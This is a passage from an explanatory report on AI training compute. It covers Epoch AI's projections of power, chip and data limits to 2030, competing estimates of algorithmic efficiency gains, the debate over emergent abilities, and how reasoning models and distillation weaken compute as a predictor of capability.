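In the same 2024 study, Epoch asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow. It measured chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

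| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
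| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Runs of up to nine months |

Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its 16,000 H100s needed about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. An aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive types of existing plant, uses about 1 gigawatt.

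Chips were the next tightest constraint. A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. The bottlenecks were the memory that sits beside each processor and the packaging that joins the two. Manufacturers planned to expand production of both quickly.

The *latency* limit arises because a model has to finish adjusting to one batch of text before it starts the next. More chips can share the work within a batch, but signals still take time to pass between them and through the model's layers. Beyond some size, a training run would need too many steps to fit into nine months. Epoch found this limit far enough away to ignore until after 2030.

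According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At that rate of doubling, a single site would reach 20 million in early 2029.

Announced plans imply slower growth than the trend. The largest is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents due by January 2028, when the trend would give more than 5 million. Capacity would double only every 11 months from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. At that rate, a site with 20 million H100-equivalents would open in the first half of 2030, leaving just enough time for a training run of several months. Developers may announce larger sites before then, or spread a run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini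 Ultra. Plans have been brought forward as well as delayed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030.

Chip supply also looks ample. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the world total in January 2026. Capacity has lately grown about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would pass 100 million H100 equivalents early in 2028. In the study's central projection, power for American AI data centres rises from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the actual draw at tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026. If about half of that was in the United States, as Epoch has assumed elsewhere, American power use was above the study's projection.

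Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 implies a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and 10²⁷ by late 2026. Grok 4 was well above that trend when it came out in 2025, but Epoch still listed it as the largest known run a year later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for a pause in *pretraining*, the main stage of training on text: companies ran short of GPUs, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. Several sites now have more than that, so the shortage alone no longer explains the absence of larger known runs. Companies may also have done larger runs without disclosing them.

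The 2024 study did not try to predict whether companies would pay for all this. By June 2026, capital spending at five of the largest American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update, still judged growth to 2030 feasible, but listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Carey had made money the central question in 2018. The limits Epoch measured have held up well so far, but they concern what developers could build, and investors could fund much less.

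### When companies stopped publishing

OpenAI published the details that outsiders needed to calculate GPT-3's training compute, but did not do so for GPT-4. Other leading developers also became more secretive, so outsiders had to infer the missing figures. For example, the 2024 data-stock paper estimated the size of the datasets behind GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at 13 trillion tokens, using Epoch's estimate of their compute, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming the Chinchilla ratio. The token estimate can't be used to test the compute estimate or the Chinchilla ratio, because it depends on both.

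*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same concern about the compute trend. It notes that most estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal, and that assumptions about other trends, such as efficiency gains, may have influenced them. It also attributes to Epoch a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for annual growth in compute between 2022 and 2024. Over two years, that range would span from a doubling to a 140-fold increase.

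Epoch AI's own headline ranges are much narrower. In the 2024 analysis that the paper cites, Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth as 4-fold to 5-fold a year. Its 2026 estimate for frontier language models is 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. Neither figure confirms the wide interval, for which the only source so far is the paper's footnote. The figures need not conflict, because two years contain few very large models, so an interval for that period should be much wider than one for six years. The narrower interval is little help in judging whether growth has recently slowed.

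Epoch responded by measuring things that are harder to hide. It estimates chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, and follows the construction and power supply of data centres through satellite images and building permits. It also estimates what AI companies spend on compute. By November 2026 these sources gave a detailed picture of the industry:

- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.
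- Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.
- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.
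- A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of these totals are more reliable than the estimates they replaced, because a gigawatt building is visible from space and listed companies have to report their revenue. But we can learn little about a single model from a total. Running at 30% of its peak speed for 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the training compute of Grok 4. That is the upper limit for one such run at the site. Cursor and Anthropic also use Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI might divide its share among many smaller runs, or among experiments that never lead to a product. A model could also exceed the limit if its developer trains it at several sites at once.

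How the industry divides its compute is also uncertain. In a study of power demand, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and *inference* (running finished models) each use roughly a third, but could not say how that split would change. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. These companies could therefore train much larger models for a while even if the world total did not grow, by taking a bigger share or by moving chips from inference to training. But if demand from users grows, total compute can rise quickly while the largest training runs stay the same size.

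H100-equivalents become a less informative unit as inference grows, because how fast a chip serves users depends on its memory and its connections to other chips as well as on FLOP/s. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a count of H100-equivalents would have missed much of the increase.

Companies could fill many of these gaps without revealing how they build their models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that developers could feasibly publish. One of the most important, which outsiders cannot work out from satellite images or sales figures, is how each company divides its research budget among staff, data, experiments and the AI systems that help with the research.

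## Measuring algorithmic efficiency, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency directly, as they can chips, dollars and words, so they infer it from how well models built at different times perform with a given amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 by retraining a series of small image classifiers. Retraining a decade of large language models would cost far too much, so later researchers have mostly relied on developers' published results.

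In those results, newer models usually combine better methods with more compute, so when a new model beats an old one, it is hard to tell how much the methods and the compute each contributed. Models built with old methods and enormous amounts of compute would make the most useful comparisons, but hardly any exist.

### A scaling law with a date in it

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu addressed this problem for image classifiers by adding time to a scaling law, and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough published detail to use. Each had a published or newly measured loss on one of three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia.

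Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula for loss, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

If b were 0.5, a model could match one from a year earlier that was trained on e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much text. The main version omits the floor E because the data were too sparse to estimate it well and it made little difference to the result. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

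The published coefficients imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.9, for a halving time of 0.72 years. Refitting on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The point estimates attribute nearly all the gain to better use of text and almost none to better use of parameters, but neither rate is statistically significant on its own. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this split. The total gain was much more stable.

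A halving time of 8.4 months means 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year, so efficiency rises 2^1.43 = 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so effective compute was growing nearly 11-fold a year (4 × 2.7). If a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 4 × 10²⁵ the next, the effective compute in the second year would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount needed to match the second year's results with the first year's methods.

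Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a million-fold. Together these amount to a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, with physical compute contributing 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. They also compared pairs of models and divided the improvement between more compute and better methods, averaging over the different orders in which the changes could have happened. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute this way. Its share was 59% between a simple network of 2012 and a better one of 2016, and 87% between a language model of 2018 and DeepMind's Gopher.

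The 22,000-fold gain is extrapolated from a yearly rate, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that size. Ho and colleagues also tried the cruder method of picking an old model and measuring how much less compute later models needed to match it. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months when the target was GPT-2 and every 14.9 months when it was Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, so the choice of target changed the rate by a factor of 2.5.

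### Developers are not equally efficient

The fit assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to compute and underestimates how fast efficiency improves. It overestimates the rate if developers who are short of chips work harder on efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, which Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With newer data, the central estimate stayed the same, but the 95% interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

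The assumption is false. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. They estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as much. Microsoft's lead may be partly due to the synthetic data used to train its small Phi models, since the compute used to produce such data doesn't count towards a model's own training. Even among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

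With those differences removed, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, whose midpoints are a little under 20 months apart. That is about 3.4-fold a year, close to the central estimate of 2.7, even though Mertens and colleagues used a test of general knowledge and reasoning instead of loss. The same method gives about 4.3-fold on a mathematics test.

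They also agree with Ho and colleagues that compute contributed more than methods at the frontier. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's score in the first part of the period and 88% in the last, after the compute behind the best model had risen nearly 5,000-fold. Efficiency mattered much more for developers trying to match an existing score with little compute. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

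### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of what people want from a model, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, until the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigned each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is about 50% when the two are equal. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

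To get from capability to efficiency, the team assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the contribution of better methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within a generation Meta had used the same methods at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

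This separates the effect of methods from that of scale, but the estimate rests on only 12 models from one company. The estimated rate is about fivefold a year for the first generation of Llama and fourfold for the second, but 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and the team could not explain why. Including the uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between 1-fold, meaning no progress, and 50-fold. When the team estimated k from every model with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7-fold. That figure is probably too low, because the larger models also tended to have better methods, which makes compute look more valuable than it is.

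Direct comparisons between older models and newer ones that matched them with less compute gave estimates of efficiency gains ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and had used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

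*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar method over longer periods. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes using subjective weights. The result is a 60-fold efficiency gain per year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. Epoch AI reports that the median slope was 16-fold per year, so the average depends heavily on the weights.

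### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can change the method and hold everything else fixed. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT started with a small *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They undid improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called an *LSTM*, multiplied to 21.7-fold. The combined gain was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements' effects partly overlapped. Generous allowances for better data and other changes the team had not tested raised the total to 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

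Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The reason is that loss falls faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. If the loss above the floor is proportional to C^−α for the old method and C^−α′ for the new one, the saving in compute is proportional to

C^(1 − α/α′)

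With α at 0.07 and α′ at 0.10, the saving is proportional to C^0.3, so it doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. If compute quadruples every year, the saving grows by about 50% a year, even without further inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that the switch to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimated that Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data had reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by 2.6. The estimated total is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the savings from both grow with the amount of compute used.

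That leaves a 6.5-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to better data, improvements they left out or errors in the curves. The gap is larger over equal periods, because their total covers 11 years and a halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of more than 50,000-fold in that time.

The experiments provide better evidence that some gains depend on scale than they do for the exact total. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extend the curve by about five orders of magnitude. The statistical evidence is also less supportive than the team suggests. The team credits Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold gain from the transformer, close to its own estimate of 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. But Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and mention a 61-fold gain only as Hernandez and Brown's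 result for translation.

### Comparing the estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which pools four earlier ones. The pooled growth rate is 0.92 on a natural-log scale, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. Tadepalli wanted to estimate the efficiency of running models, so the paper relies mainly on a measurement of inference compute and supplements it with three estimates for training. The table gives each result as the factor by which efficiency grows in a year.

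| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, pretraining only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3; with newer data, 1.5 to 64 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss in small experiments, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
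| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing capability | 60 (median slope 16) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, progress shared by all developers | 3.4 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Four of the seven central estimates lie between 2 and 3.5, but they agree less than this suggests, because Tadepalli's figure is partly an average of earlier work and the others measure different things. The 2.1-fold rate applies only to developers who kept increasing their compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year.

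The task matters because developers can choose training data to suit it. They have worked hard on mathematics and programming, but not on predicting old newspaper articles. Tests that developers target will therefore show faster progress than loss does, and some of that progress may not carry over to other work. The Rosetta Stone paper looked for this effect and found that models did slightly better on benchmarks that developers report, but the difference was not statistically significant.

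The highest estimates come from tracking the model that matches an older one with the least compute. Such models can learn by *distillation*, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This saves compute for the small model's developer, but someone must first train the large model. Frontier developers have no better model to distill, so a 60-fold rate is a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

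Distillation may also explain the falling cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates, from the prices of openly available models, that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the two rates could easily diverge because a developer can use more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run.

Most of the estimates leave out much of *post-training*, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Ho and colleagues excluded it deliberately. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, though these models also use far more compute to answer. Too little public data exists on post-training compute to establish a trend. Ho's best guess of tenfold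 is meant to include post-training, but Ho admits that the number might change from day to day.

Policy documents tend to use the lower and narrower range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year, citing "a 2024 study", which matches Ho and colleagues' original interval. The later interval, with an upper end ten times higher, better reflects what that method can establish.

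### Is effective compute a sound measure?

Effective compute combines gains in algorithmic efficiency with growth in physical compute. Counting both in the same unit makes practical sense because a developer whose methods are twice as efficient can reach the same loss with half the chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result from 11.25 down to 10. A forecaster can then describe the combined growth as one order of magnitude a year.

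The multiplication is exact if each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and many improvements come close to that. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same relation between loss and compute for a modern transformer with and without four of the improvements made since 2017. Ho and colleagues found that letting the exponents in their formula change over time did not improve its predictions of held-out results. Comparing two models directly also gives a plausible rate, which Epoch AI calculates as a gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

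When savings depend on scale, the growth rate depends on which older method the forecaster uses as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is always twice as high, so it doesn't grow. Both figures are correct, but only the second comparison shows what a developer who already has transformers would gain. Hernandez and Brown's method has the same weakness in principle, since it always uses AlexNet as the baseline.

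Effective compute also combines different kinds of progress in one number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by someone who says they have no experience training language models, tries to separate them. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. As a check, the post compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it for $73. It divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for running the hardware better and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, but they show how a 100-fold gain from everything except cheaper hardware, or 1.9-fold a year, could include only a fivefold gain from better learning methods.

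Some of these gains have a ceiling. A developer who raises chip utilization from 30% to 60% has doubled efficiency, but can't double it again this way. The same gain can also be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because they are harder to connect, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An insider could reasonably call that a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. An outsider who assumes 60% utilization throughout has already counted it as growth in compute. According to the post, this may explain part of a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year.

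Better data may be the largest hidden component of the measured efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks such estimates, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho suggests that most of the progress might have come from better data. A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. But Ho is not yet convinced that the numbers support this explanation, and thinks that gains that depend on scale were also important.

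The distinction matters most if compute stops growing. If past gains came mainly from methods that save more compute at larger scales, efficiency growth would also slow sharply, and effective compute would lose both of its sources of growth. If they came mainly from better data, they could continue as long as developers kept finding or making it. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its 2026 essay although training compute grew little, which supports the data explanation. The rise of reasoning models complicates this evidence, because some of their improvement comes from using more compute to answer each question.

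## Whether compute predicts what models can do, 2022 to 2026

Predicting what a model can do from its training compute takes two steps. First, scaling laws predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from compute. Second, the loss is used to predict abilities that people care about, such as adding numbers or fixing a program. The accuracy of this second step limits how useful a forecast based on compute can be.

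### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which the second step seemed to fail. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As training compute grows, scores stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

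One test result had already misled GPT-3's developers. The model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

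| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a fully correct answer hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. A test with 100 questions would barely distinguish the first two rows.

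Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Neither rule gives partial credit.

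Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because each answer is a single choice. A model scores nothing on a question until it gives the right option the highest probability, even if that probability has been rising for some time. The Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, improves as that probability rises. With this score, the jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared.

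*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on MMLU and a second exam-style test improves sharply once loss falls below a certain level, even under the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cut-off for a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

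Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the scoring explanation. On six tasks they found that loss improved while scores were still flat, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. That is the more serious problem for forecasting, because a person who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with fewer wrong digits. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can work out in advance how it translates into success.

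### How well compute predicts scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a simple relation between loss and performance. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Larger models can still do better on some of these irregular tasks, such as those where performance jumped. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in another's, though both teams had trained models on some of the same text.

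Differences in training data explain some of the irregularity. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their size and design differ. An outsider comparing models from several companies can't keep the data fixed the way a developer can.

Forecasts made under such controlled conditions can be accurate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers predicted a model's success rate from models trained with less compute. The error was about 10% as long as at least one of those models used a hundredth or more of the predicted model's compute. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 100 is about three years of growth. The test covered only one benchmark, but *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream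 Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with compute.

Across the industry, compute is a better guide to the best score any model achieves than to a particular model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. It fitted this ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

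That result is weaker than it may look. Most of the periods were only three months long, so the forecasts were short-range. Using compute reduced the average forecasting error by about a fifth compared with a ceiling that ignored compute. Many models also scored far below the ceiling for their compute.

Mathematics was the main exception, because the ceiling kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of the gain may come from training small models on more text, which uses more compute. But scores on knowledge tests rose much less, and they found that models that had only been pretrained were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro and far below it in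 mathematics. Much of the difference therefore came from what developers did after pretraining.

### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*. Developers train such models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Pretraining compute doesn't include the compute used for reinforcement learning or the inference compute used for this reasoning.

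*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes two basic ways to use inference compute. A model can reason for longer in a single attempt, or it can make many attempts and choose among them. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The user still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a test and hard for business advice. Accuracy often rises by roughly the same amount each time inference compute doubles. Step-by-step reasoning can also improve results on tasks where making models larger had not, so whether an ability appears can depend on how people use the model.

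As a result, pretraining compute can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in early 2025 as its largest model, scores 2.09 on the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper. The small reasoning model o3-mini scores 2.29 when set to reason at length. OpenAI has not said which model it built o1 from, but many outsiders assume it was GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o and o1 share the same pretraining but score 1.77 and 2.28, a difference equal to about 11 months of progress at the frontier.

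Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the large model's training compute isn't counted in the small model's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, which is brief further training on a particular kind of task, typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. Anyone who can download a strong model can therefore adapt it with little compute.

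### Diminishing returns

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that even very large differences in compute will eventually matter little. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms that get 2.8 times more efficient each year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

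They then use a Chinchilla-style scaling law:

L = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Suppose both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, so each has a loss of 2.55. The leader pulls ahead for a little over three years, until the gap in loss reaches 0.20. After that the leader is so close to the floor of 1.7 that it has little left to gain, while the meek developer is still improving. After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09.

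The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the smaller exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the gap would keep growing for nine or ten years. The model also gives both developers the same gains from algorithms. Gundlach's other work, on the origin of algorithmic progress, found that some of the largest gains grow with the amount of compute used. If so, a developer with $1,000 would benefit less, and the gap would close more slowly.

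Models with a small gap in loss can also differ greatly in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so learning to add hardly changes the average loss. Long tasks also magnify small differences. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, compared with 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task has more steps.

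The evidence from released models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best ones. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Their floor is the loss of a model that imitates human text perfectly, and a model that learns by solving new problems may go beyond that.

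### Was it the wrong compute?

Some of the apparent failures of compute as a predictor come from counting only pretraining compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 hypothesis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that a developer could halve training compute and keep the same performance by doubling inference compute. If so, a model that used 100 times as much compute to answer would perform as if it had used 100 times as much in training. That could explain why o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5.

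A model's total compute is hard to count. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Inference compute depends on how long a user lets the model reason, so a single model can have many totals. If ten small models learn from one large one, there is no obvious way to divide the large model's compute among them.

Even a complete count of operations would not explain everything. Lourie and colleagues found irregular results among ordinary pretrained models, without reasoning or distillation. Data quality also matters, and counting operations does not measure it. Pretraining compute still predicts loss and gives a fair idea of the best score developers will reach on tests of knowledge. However, it has become a poor guide to performance in mathematics and to which of two models is stronger.

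### Compute thresholds in law

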